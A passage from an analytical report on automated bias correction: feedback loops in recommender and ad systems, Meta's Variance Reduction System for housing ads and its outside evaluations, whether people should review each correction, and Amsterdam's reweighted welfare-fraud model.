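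The second correction equalised the expected number of connections that members gained from being recommended. It worked as intended, since majority members made up 65.4% of the recommended people in new connections. But each connection also includes the person who viewed the recommendation. Majority members made up 68.7% of viewers and recommended people combined, which implies that they were about 72% of the viewers. Neither correction affected how often people looked at recommendations or how many connections they made when they did.

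Akpinar and colleagues also proved that equal exposure generally doesn't equalise networks, using a simpler model in which each newcomer makes one connection. Let *r* be the minority's share of newcomers. Let *m* be the chance that a minority newcomer connects to a minority member, and *n* the same chance for a majority newcomer. The minority's share of all connection ends settles at

½ × [*r* + *r* × *m* + (1 − *r*) × *n*].

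Suppose *r* is 35% and people accept 70% of suggestions from their own group and 30% from the other. With equal exposure, *m* is 56% and *n* is 19%, so the minority's share settles at 33.3% instead of 35%. The majority's average network stays about 8% larger than the minority's, compared with 13% without the correction.

In this model, a correction that keeps adapting to the current state of the network can reach equal averages by adjusting the suggestions so that each newcomer has a 35% chance of connecting to a minority member. This works because the model's newcomers arrive in the right proportions and make one connection each. It would not be enough in the larger simulation, where majority members are more active viewers.

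FairCo works in its own setting partly because an article's relevance doesn't depend on its past exposure and readers arrive regardless of what the site showed earlier. In a social network, exposure creates connections, which make a member more relevant to others and more active as a viewer. A controller that allocated exposure by merit would therefore show majority members more as their networks grew. It could keep its measured gap at zero while the difference in network size between the majority and minority widened.

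### When badly served users leave

Users can also stop supplying data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied a service that retrains on data from the people who still use it. Retraining makes the sampling loop from the first section worse. When speakers with one accent give up on a speech recogniser, the next model is trained on fewer recordings of them and makes more errors on their speech.

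This can happen even when a service starts out fair. In one of their examples, adapted here, a service must choose a single setting. Half its users want +1 and half want −1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the preferred value. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it chooses 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss), 37% of each group remain, and equal numbers of new users join.

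The balance is unstable. If one group happens to reach 52% of users, the setting moves slightly towards that group's preference, more of its members stay, and its lead grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the setting matches that preference, and only about 2% of the other group's users stay each round.

#### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues minimised a worst-case loss instead of the average loss. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, uses the loss on the least favourable reweighting of the data within a set limit. In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a cut-off and squares the excess for the rest, so it concentrates on the people the model serves worst. With a cut-off of 1, a loss of 0.5 counts as 0, a loss of 1.5 as 0.25 and a loss of 2 as 1.

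The method needs no group labels, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the method caps the average loss of every group above that size. If the cap is low enough, each group also keeps at least its minimum share of users in the next round. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

In a simulation with two equal-sized groups, ordinary training started with high accuracy for both, but in most runs one group was losing accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training kept accuracy at about 80%.

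The researchers also tested autocomplete systems on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. Workers typed tweets written in either African-American English or standard American English, then said whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, worst-case training raised the share who said they would stay from 70% to 85% and median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. However, the workers were copying other people's tweets, and the researchers simulated the long-run user numbers from the workers' stated intentions.

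Worst-case training can't distinguish a neglected minority from noisy or malicious data, since both produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Restaurants in four American cities

A recommendation to visit a restaurant also affects the other diners, because it changes whom they meet. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated recommendation feedback loops in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used 2016–17 phone location records for 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), split equally among four income groups based on home neighbourhood.

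The simulated residents kept their real schedules, but for each food trip an algorithm recommended up to 20 venues that were within reach and had space, and the resident went to one of them. The algorithm retrained every week for about three years, using the previous four months of visits. In a comparison run, it trained only once.

Weng and colleagues measured segregation by how unevenly a person's time at venues was spread across the income groups around them. The scale runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for contact with a single group. A person whose contacts were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from the four groups would score 0.27. The results for Boston were:

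| What the algorithm ranks by | Accuracy on past visits | Segregation | Venues with no visits, weekly retraining | Venues with no visits, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| Similar venues | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% | 5.1% |
| Similar people's visits | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% | 19.3% |
| Where everyone goes next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% | 12.0% |
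| Real visits, for comparison | – | 0.291 | – | – |

The most accurate algorithm left people 15–21% more segregated than their real visits did, depending on the area. It predicts well because people return to familiar places, and its recommendations then keep sending them to those places. Retraining accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in segregation. But retraining reduced segregation under the two least accurate algorithms, so the effect of the feedback loop depends on what the algorithm learns from.

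Across all areas and algorithms, at least a fifth of venues received no visits from the simulated residents in a typical three-month period near the end of the simulation. Retraining caused 55–75% of this loss, which was greatest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with. These venues may still have had other customers, because the simulated residents were only a small part of the population. The small sample doesn't explain the result, though, since only 3% of venues went unvisited when simulated Boston residents chose at random among the available venues.

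#### Promoting less popular venues

In Boston, the researchers also tested a re-ranking step that gives a larger boost to venues that fewer residents have recently visited. When they allowed each algorithm to lose up to 15% of its accuracy on past visits, the step cut the number of unvisited venues by 54–75%. Segregation fell by 4–14% under three of the algorithms and rose by 1% under the fourth. Under the most accurate algorithm, segregation fell from 21% above the real level to 13% above it.

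The boost shrinks as visits recover, so this step works like a controller for popularity. It doesn't measure segregation, which may explain why it reduced segregation much less than it reduced the number of unvisited venues. Another method matched recommendations to the share of less popular venues in each person's past visits and had little effect. That share was small, so the target preserved most of the original imbalance.

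Weng and colleagues used data on real trips but assumed how residents would respond to recommendations. In their main simulations, residents followed every recommendation. When the researchers lowered the share of recommendations followed to between 25% and 75% in Boston, fewer venues went unvisited, but the algorithms' ranking on segregation stayed the same.

### What live platforms have tested

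Long-run evidence about corrections is scarce. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a correction over several rounds of retraining or in a live A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of the system. Only six of these measured both fairness and performance.

LinkedIn ran one of the largest live tests, according to *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019). For three weeks in 2018, half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw candidate lists re-ranked to reflect the gender mix of the qualified candidates. With re-ranking, more than 95% of searches met this standard, nearly three times the share without it. LinkedIn then extended the method to all recruiters. The test is strong evidence that re-ranking changed who appeared in the lists,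 but it doesn't establish whether it changed who got hired.

*Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) reports a live test of a correction that gave infrequent users, who are not a protected group, more exposure in connection recommendations. Invitations sent to them rose by 5.7% and accepted invitations by 4.9%, with no significant change for frequent users. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulation, corrections also helped the disadvantaged group, but the difference in network size kept growing afterwards. The live test doesn't show whether the same thing happened on the platform.

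Ordinary A/B tests are also poorly suited to measuring effects on the people who supply the items. If a video platform splits only its viewers, both groups see the same creators, which leaves no unaffected creators for comparison. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes how the video platform Kwai instead assigned separate sets of creators to each version. Even then, creators' activity changed too slowly for a single experiment to detect easily. Netflix periodically runs longer tests on a small share of its members to measure long-term progress, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

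Live and simulated results don't always agree. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the loop broadened what each simulated shopper bought while concentrating total demand on fewer products. Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse pattern. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a platform for short-term jobs redirected recommendations towards active job listings. Exposure shifted within a month, as a simulation had predicted, but the share of jobs filled didn't detectably rise. The simulation predicts sizeable gains later, but the live test was too short to check this.

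*Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) provides the best evidence from a live system that a correction can benefit from the feedback loop. It describes a system that guarantees items a minimum amount of exposure and stops promoting each one once it reaches that minimum. Over the long term, the correction supplied only about 40% of the minimum, and the main recommender, which trained on the resulting data, supplied the rest. Placing the promoted items higher in the list increased their exposure but significantly worsened the platform's main performance measures.

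## Ad delivery: Meta's Variance Reduction System

The public record is much fuller for a system that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built to settle a discrimination case. From January 2023, its Variance Reduction System (VRS) measured who was seeing each housing ad in the United States and changed the ad's bids when that audience differed from the people who could have seen it. No person approved each change, so this is automated bias correction in the strict sense.

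### How the case arose

An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta decides who within it sees the ad. Each time someone reaches a space for an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains how the auction scores them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality.

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the model predicts that women will click less often, or if other advertisers bid more to show ads to women, the ad will reach mostly men even though the advertiser excluded nobody.

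Early complaints about Meta concerned advertisers' targeting choices. In 2019, after a settlement with civil-rights groups, the company stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. Around the same time, outside researchers found that ad delivery could favour some groups even when the advertiser chose a very broad audience.

The US housing department filed a complaint in 2018, and the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes this as the federal government's first case about algorithmic bias under that law. The two sides had already reached a settlement, which the court approved on 27 June. Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also gave up a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing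 customers.

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) mainly required Meta to build the VRS. It set no numerical targets and would have lapsed within months if the parties hadn't agreed on some. They agreed on targets in January 2023, which extended court oversight to 27 June 2026. Meta also chose to apply the system to employment and credit ads, which the settlement didn't cover.

### What "variance" measures

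The VRS compares two sets of percentages. The first is the eligible ratio, which describes the people who could have seen the ad. They are the users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each user is weighted by the number of ads they saw. If 1,000 eligible men saw 100 ads each and 1,000 eligible women saw 150 each, the eligible ratio would be 40% men and 60% women.

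The second is the delivery ratio, which is each group's share of the times Meta has shown this particular ad, known as impressions. If half of them went to men, the variance is

½ × (|40% − 50%| + |60% − 50%|) = 10%.

Meta uses "variance" to mean the smallest share of impressions it would have to move from one group to another to match the eligible ratio, which differs from the statistical meaning. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code using BISG, the method whose errors an earlier section described.

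The calculation for race uses four groups, and here the measure has a weakness. Both of these invented ads have a variance of 10%:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio, first ad | Delivery ratio, second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 65% | 65% |
| Black | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 10% |

Black users get only a third of the impressions for the second ad that the eligible ratio implies, yet the ad would meet a 10% limit. A fixed limit in percentage points protects a small group less than a large one.

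The baseline also depends on Meta's earlier decisions, because the eligible ratio counts ads that Meta has already delivered. If members of one group start using Facebook less, they see fewer ads, their share of the eligible ratio falls, and so does the controller's target for showing them housing ads. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, that such goals should not depend on past ad delivery. However, the baseline covers every ad a person saw in a month, so a single housing ad hardly affects it.

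### One cycle of the controller

Meta shows the first *k* impressions of a new ad without correction. It then counts how many went to each group and adds random noise to the counts. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to work out any individual's sex or race from the totals. The VRS calculates the variance from the noisy counts, and the controller uses the result to adjust bids during the next *k* impressions. This cycle repeats until the ad stops running.

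The controller adjusts delivery by applying a multiplier to the ad's bid. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of $5, an estimated action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.03, which gives it a total value of 0.13. It loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.15. With a multiplier of 1.3, the housing ad's total value rises to 0.16 and it wins. Leaving the bid unchanged makes the ad more likely to lose, which helps when the person belongs to a group that has already received too many impressions.

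Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning in an offline simulation, where it applied multipliers at random and received a reward when the variance fell. Unlike the controllers earlier in this report, this one has no gain that an operator can check against a stability limit.

It also receives no information about the age, sex or race of the person who might see the ad. It gets a numerical summary of the content and ads that person has interacted with, and the latest overall variance. It uses these to predict whether showing the ad to this person would help reduce the variance. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, and the correction would be unlikely to work without that correlation.

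The VRS is designed to reduce variance by age, sex and estimated race at once, although the settlement covers only sex and estimated race. These aims can conflict, because one more impression may improve the balance by race but worsen it by sex. The system responds to variance from any cause, including chance.

#### Small batches and old readings

Meta hasn't disclosed the value of *k*, but it gives an example with *k* = 15. An ad with 15,000 impressions would then go through 1,000 cycles, and one with 150 would go through only ten. A smaller *k* would allow more corrections but weaken the privacy protection.

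Batches of this size produce very noisy readings. If each reading covers one batch of 15 impressions and the ad is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, chance alone produces an average variance of about 10%. The privacy noise adds to that. A controller that reacted fully to every reading would mostly be responding to noise, though errors partly cancel out over hundreds of batches.

Meta lists two further difficulties. Readings arrive late, which matters most when an ad's delivery suddenly speeds up. The controller also has to use an estimate of who will be online, so an unexpected rush of visitors can leave variance that it could not correct. Meta expected "a substantial, albeit imperfect, reduction in variance".

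### The targets and the reviewer

The targets don't require every ad to be balanced. They set the share of housing ads, called coverage, whose final variance must be within a limit. In a joint letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) and Meta set out three stages, the last of which then applied until the agreement ended. The table gives the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

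| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 onwards | Result, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a second, slightly lower set of targets that covered all ads with at least 300 impressions. Some allowance for small ads is reasonable. If an ad has 300 impressions and each is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, chance alone will push its variance by sex above 5% about 7% of the time.

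The independent reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid. The Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse verified Meta's compliance in all five reports the department lists, which cover January 2023 to August 2024.

Guidehouse received Meta's impression counts by group for each housing ad and recalculated the variance and coverage. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. Because both calculations started from Meta's counts, the match rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but not in the counts themselves.

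Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested the earlier steps on artificial data for 10 million users and 10,000 ads. Meta's sampling of eligible users was consistent with random selection. The rule for assigning race made some difference. Meta assigns a race when BISG gives it a probability of at least 50%. In one test, Guidehouse used a 60% threshold and found 80.5% of ads within the 10% limit, compared with 78.6% in Meta's calculation. At the 5% limit, Guidehouse's figure was 52.2% and Meta's was 54.1%.

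Guidehouse also tested how much gaps in the real data could affect the results. It assumed that every ad with a badly undersized sample or inconsistent impression counts had failed. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage by race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1%.

The reviewer could not confirm that Meta had counted impressions correctly, ran no test ads of its own, and received no information on what advertisers paid. Coverage also doesn't show how many ads would have met the limits without the VRS. Measuring that would require a holdout or a comparable test.

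### The external evaluation

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California ran using only the tools available to any advertiser. They ran each ad twice, once with the VRS and once without, and switched the system on by declaring the ad to be about housing. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

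Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white voters and of men and women. Meta reports the location but not the race of the people who see an ad. To infer race from location, the researchers listed only Black voters in some parts of the state and only white voters in others. Six ads, two traits (race and gender) and three audiences made 36 pairs.

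Without the VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs where it was measured. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the VRS.

The researchers couldn't observe the eligible ratio, so they estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the VRS. The estimates were 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. This method is partly circular, because ads with similar delivery ratios will be close to their own average even if that average differs from the true eligible ratio. The experiment therefore shows that the VRS made delivery more uniform, but it gives weaker evidence that delivery matched the true eligible ratio.

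The makeup of the matched audiences supports the estimate. When the researchers uploaded their lists, Meta could match a larger share of some groups than others to real accounts. The matched audiences were about 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% men and 55% women, very close to the estimated ratios. But these percentages are shares of people, while the eligible ratio also depends on how many ads each person saw.

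#### Fewer people for the same money

Across all the pairs, the VRS reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. Most of the cost increase follows from the smaller audience, since with a fixed budget, reaching 9.82% fewer people would by itself raise the cost per person by about 11%.

The two copies of each ad had to run on different audiences to avoid competing with each other, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs. None of the ads was a real housing ad, and all were small and brief, so the results don't show what the VRS does to a campaign that runs for months.

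#### Employment and credit ads

Meta said that it applied the same system to employment and credit ads. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair-product ad under each category, again with three audiences:

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| No special category, so no VRS | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

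The employment and credit versions stayed more than 10% from the estimated baseline, so the correction was much weaker where no court required it. This evidence comes from a single product, and Meta may have set a looser limit for these versions instead of failing to meet the limit used where a court required the correction. It hasn't published its targets for employment or credit.

### How an ad can pass without reaching more people

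The correction is meant to give people a fairer chance of hearing about a home. Its target measures something narrower, and Imana and colleagues identified three ways to meet it without improving access.

#### Repeated showings

The VRS measures variance in impressions, so it counts repeat views by the same person separately. If the eligible ratio is half men and half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. Raising bids for people who resemble the under-served group could produce a milder version of this imbalance if the ad keeps winning auctions for the same few heavy users. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached in each group.

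#### Exempting the largest ads

An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit, even if those ads have the most impressions.

To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues examined almost 33,000 US political ads from 2024, which received 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of the ads, the share that may fail the looser limit, received 78.9% of the impressions. At the stricter 5% limit, 39% of ads may fail, and the largest 39% received 90.3% of the impressions.

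This calculation shows only what the rules allow. It assumes that housing ads vary in size as much as political ads do, and it isn't evidence that Meta exempted large ads. The Justice Department announced that the VRS would operate on all housing ads, and Meta's design should work better on large ads because they go through more cycles. In mid-2024, coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than in the wider set. But that category is too broad to show whether the largest campaigns met the limit, because it includes ads with 1,100 impressions as well as ads with several million. Reporting coverage by impressions as well as by ads would show this.

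#### Levelling down

The VRS can reward levelling down because variance depends only on each group's share of impressions, not on the total.

Suppose an advertiser has $20 to spend and the eligible ratio is again half men and half women. Other advertisers compete harder for women, so an impression costs 1 cent for a man and 2 cents for a woman. The table shows four invented outcomes:

| Outcome | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Total | Variance |
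|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 | 25% |
| Equal impressions at the same prices | 667 | 667 | 1,333 | 0% |
| Equal impressions, but higher bids raise the price for women to 4 cents | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
| Equal budgets at the original prices | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 17% |

The VRS would give a perfect score to both the second row, where women gain impressions and men lose them, and the third, where men lose two-thirds of their impressions and women gain none.

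Imana and colleagues found levelling down in real ad delivery. In four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, fewer people in both groups saw the version with the VRS. In a fifth pair, the number fell sharply in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. The ad had favoured Black users and women, so the groups that lost their lead were ones that discrimination law usually has to protect. The test still shows how the VRS behaves, but six pairs for one product can't establish how common levelling down was among housing ads.

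A controller could avoid the worst of this by also requiring, as Imana and colleagues suggest, that total impressions not fall below what the ad would have received without the VRS. They cite simulations in which fairness corrections in ad delivery risked levelling down unless they included such a condition. The controller would need a small holdout to estimate the uncorrected total. A stricter condition would set a minimum for each group, but this may be impossible on a fixed budget if some impressions cost more than others. Someone would then have to cover the extra cost, and the researchers argue that Meta should share it.

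### Meta's case

Meta defends the eligible audience as a reasonable baseline because the advertiser's targeting is already restricted. It points out that this baseline, which it and the government agreed on, ignores differences in interest. If one group is much less interested in a certain kind of job, showing its members more of those ads may displace ads for jobs they would prefer. As Meta acknowledges, these differences may themselves reflect past discrimination, so clicks alone can't establish which of them a controller should preserve.

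Civil-rights and privacy experts had advised Meta against collecting or inferring the race of identifiable individuals, so Meta built a controller that uses group totals. Noise in these totals makes the correction less precise, but a controller that used each user's estimated race would create a sensitive record and use it to decide which ads that person sees.

The paired ads cost more per person on average. Meta writes that the multipliers don't necessarily change what an advertiser pays, because the price also depends on the competing ads, but this is true of a single auction rather than the average. Meta also warns that if only one platform restricts its ads, advertisers may move to another. Neither the settlement nor the experiments measured whether advertisers moved.

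### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler correction. They divided each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 pairs.

The split campaigns reached more people in the vast majority of comparisons for each of the four categories (Black, white, female and male users), and at a lower cost per person. This shows that correcting delivery doesn't have to reduce reach as much as the VRS does. The method is also easy for advertisers to understand, whereas Meta doesn't tell them how the VRS changed their bids or costs.

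The researchers caution that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. In the last row of the table above, women get more impressions than they would without a correction, but the variance is still 17%. Splitting the budget could therefore help more people while missing the settlement's target. A controller could adjust the split after each batch, but buying more of the costlier impressions would reduce the total number of impressions.

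The method also has practical obstacles. Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by sex or race, so Meta would have to split their budgets itself. To do that, it would have to sort individual users by estimated race, which the VRS avoids. Each added trait also multiplies the number of campaigns. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands would require 24, and a small advertiser's budget might not cover them all. Imana and colleagues offer the method as evidence that better corrections exist, not as a finished replacement.

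### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Searches found no public record that the parties extended or replaced the agreement, and none showing whether Meta still uses the VRS.

Public information about the case had become sparse well before then. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five reviewer reports, but the department last updated it in January 2025. Reports were due every four months, so about five more should have followed. The Clearinghouse's copy of the court docket, from November 2025, has no entry after January 2023 and marks the case as ongoing. Law360, a legal news service, lists no coverage of the case after January 2023.

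The agreement required Meta to run the VRS and report on it only during the agreement's term. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations also lasted only for that term. Unless the parties extended the agreement, Meta has been free since the term ended to weaken the controller or switch it off without telling anyone.

Outsiders could still look for such a change by repeating the paired-ad test. If Meta had switched the system off for housing ads, declaring an ad as housing would no longer shift its audience towards the eligible ratio. The original 72 ads cost at most $1,440.

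## Deciding what a person must review

Nobody approved the changes Meta's controller made to bids, and the outside reviewer checked the results only every few months. An operator could instead ask a person to approve every correction. Whether that makes a system safer depends on what information the person has that the controller lacks, and on how well people judge corrections.

### The case for correcting without review

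The simplest argument against having a person review every correction is volume. In Meta's example, an ad with 15,000 impressions goes through 1,000 rounds of correction. If a person spent one minute on each round, a single ad would take almost 17 hours.

Review also adds delay, which can make a controller unstable. Suppose a controller calculates a correction every week from a current reading, but a committee approves it four weeks later. Each correction is then based on a four-week-old reading when it takes effect. By the formula in the section on choosing a correction, the largest stable correction falls from just under 200% of the gap to about 35%. The committee can avoid most of this reduction by recalculating the correction from the latest reading before approving it.

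A controller is also consistent, while people often treat similar cases differently. US judges who receive risk scores, for example, often make harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same score (Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

### The case for review

The operator chooses which metric a controller corrects, and that choice is a value judgement. Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness in AI* that people can disagree about what is fair depending on the context and their own position. Under EU law, for instance, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means, so the size of the gap between groups isn't enough to determine whether the rule is lawful.

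A controller also can't tell that its monitor is wrong, so it may stop at a reading of zero while a real gap remains.

Both objections support having a person choose the metric and check the monitor. They give less support for having a person approve each correction, because a reviewer who looks only at the controller's dashboard will see the same false reading of zero.

### How well people oversee algorithms

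Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some require oversight to be "meaningful". Green concludes that most research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work reliably.

One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police in London judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. A reviewer who sees a controller shrink a gap smoothly to zero is under similar pressure to agree with it.

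People also override algorithms when they shouldn't. In experiments, some of them by Green, participants struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and they usually made the result worse when they departed from the algorithm's advice. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

The usual remedies haven't worked well. Explaining predictions didn't help people use them better and sometimes increased their trust in wrong answers. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion is more promising.

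Green also cites contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Human review therefore doesn't always fail, but an operator can't assume that its own reviewers will do as well.

The number of overrides also doesn't show whether review works, because a reviewer could meet a quota of disagreements by reversing good decisions. Some official guidance nonetheless treats a reviewer's nearly constant agreement with an algorithm as evidence that the decision is really automated.

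A weak reviewer can also take the blame for other people's choices. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief, who had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed poor investigative work. Green argues that the leaders who chose to use the system bore more responsibility than the officers who relied on the match.

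This evidence mostly concerns people judging one prediction at a time, so it counts more against having a person approve every correction than against periodic review of the metric, the monitor and the long-run results. Green recommends a move in that direction, to what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval.

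How much to automate would then depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is given the stakes. Green would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm only if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. Those tests have to cover how people use the model as well as the model itself. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, Green describes tools that meet their targets for accuracy and fairness but fail because the people meant to use them misunderstand the information or don't want it.

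### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm is a useful test case because the city put unusual effort into reviewing it. Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI* recounts that biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system, and that the city wanted to avoid repeating this. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists a data-protection assessment, a human-rights assessment and an ethical guide for the system, called Smart Check.

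Smart Check predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation, a decision staff had previously made. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background, and sent applicants who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of the tests. The newsroom analysed the model's code and designed tests that the city ran on its own records.

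#### One model, four answers

The original model produced these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
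| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

A controller that targeted the last measure would have flagged more non-Dutch applicants or fewer Dutch ones, which would have widened the other gaps. The measures conflict partly because the base rates differ. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, so the difference may reflect bias.

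The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It rejected the fourth as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

#### The reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

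The city then reweighted the training data, using the general approach described earlier:

| Past cases | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled investigation-worthy | More weight | Less weight |
| Labelled not investigation-worthy | Less weight | More weight |

After the city retrained the model on these data, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags.

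The difference between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, persisted. Full-time parents who did not warrant investigation had already been more likely to be flagged than others who did not, and that gap widened. Among flagged applicants, the difference in how often the model was wrong also grew substantially.

#### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model to screen every new application. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, when the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation.

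Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, while staff had normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The threshold was therefore probably too low for the real population, but this doesn't explain why the gap reversed. Overcorrection may have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the difference between men and women also appears to have reversed, and nobody had reweighted the data by gender. Chance could also have played a role, since the data covered only three months of applications.

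The comparison has other weak points. Lighthouse Reports saw only totals because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The model had completely replaced screening by staff, so there was no holdout to show how the old process would have treated the same applicants. In earlier data from that process, the city had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants apparently more often than non-Dutch ones, and the pilot's gaps ran in the same directions.

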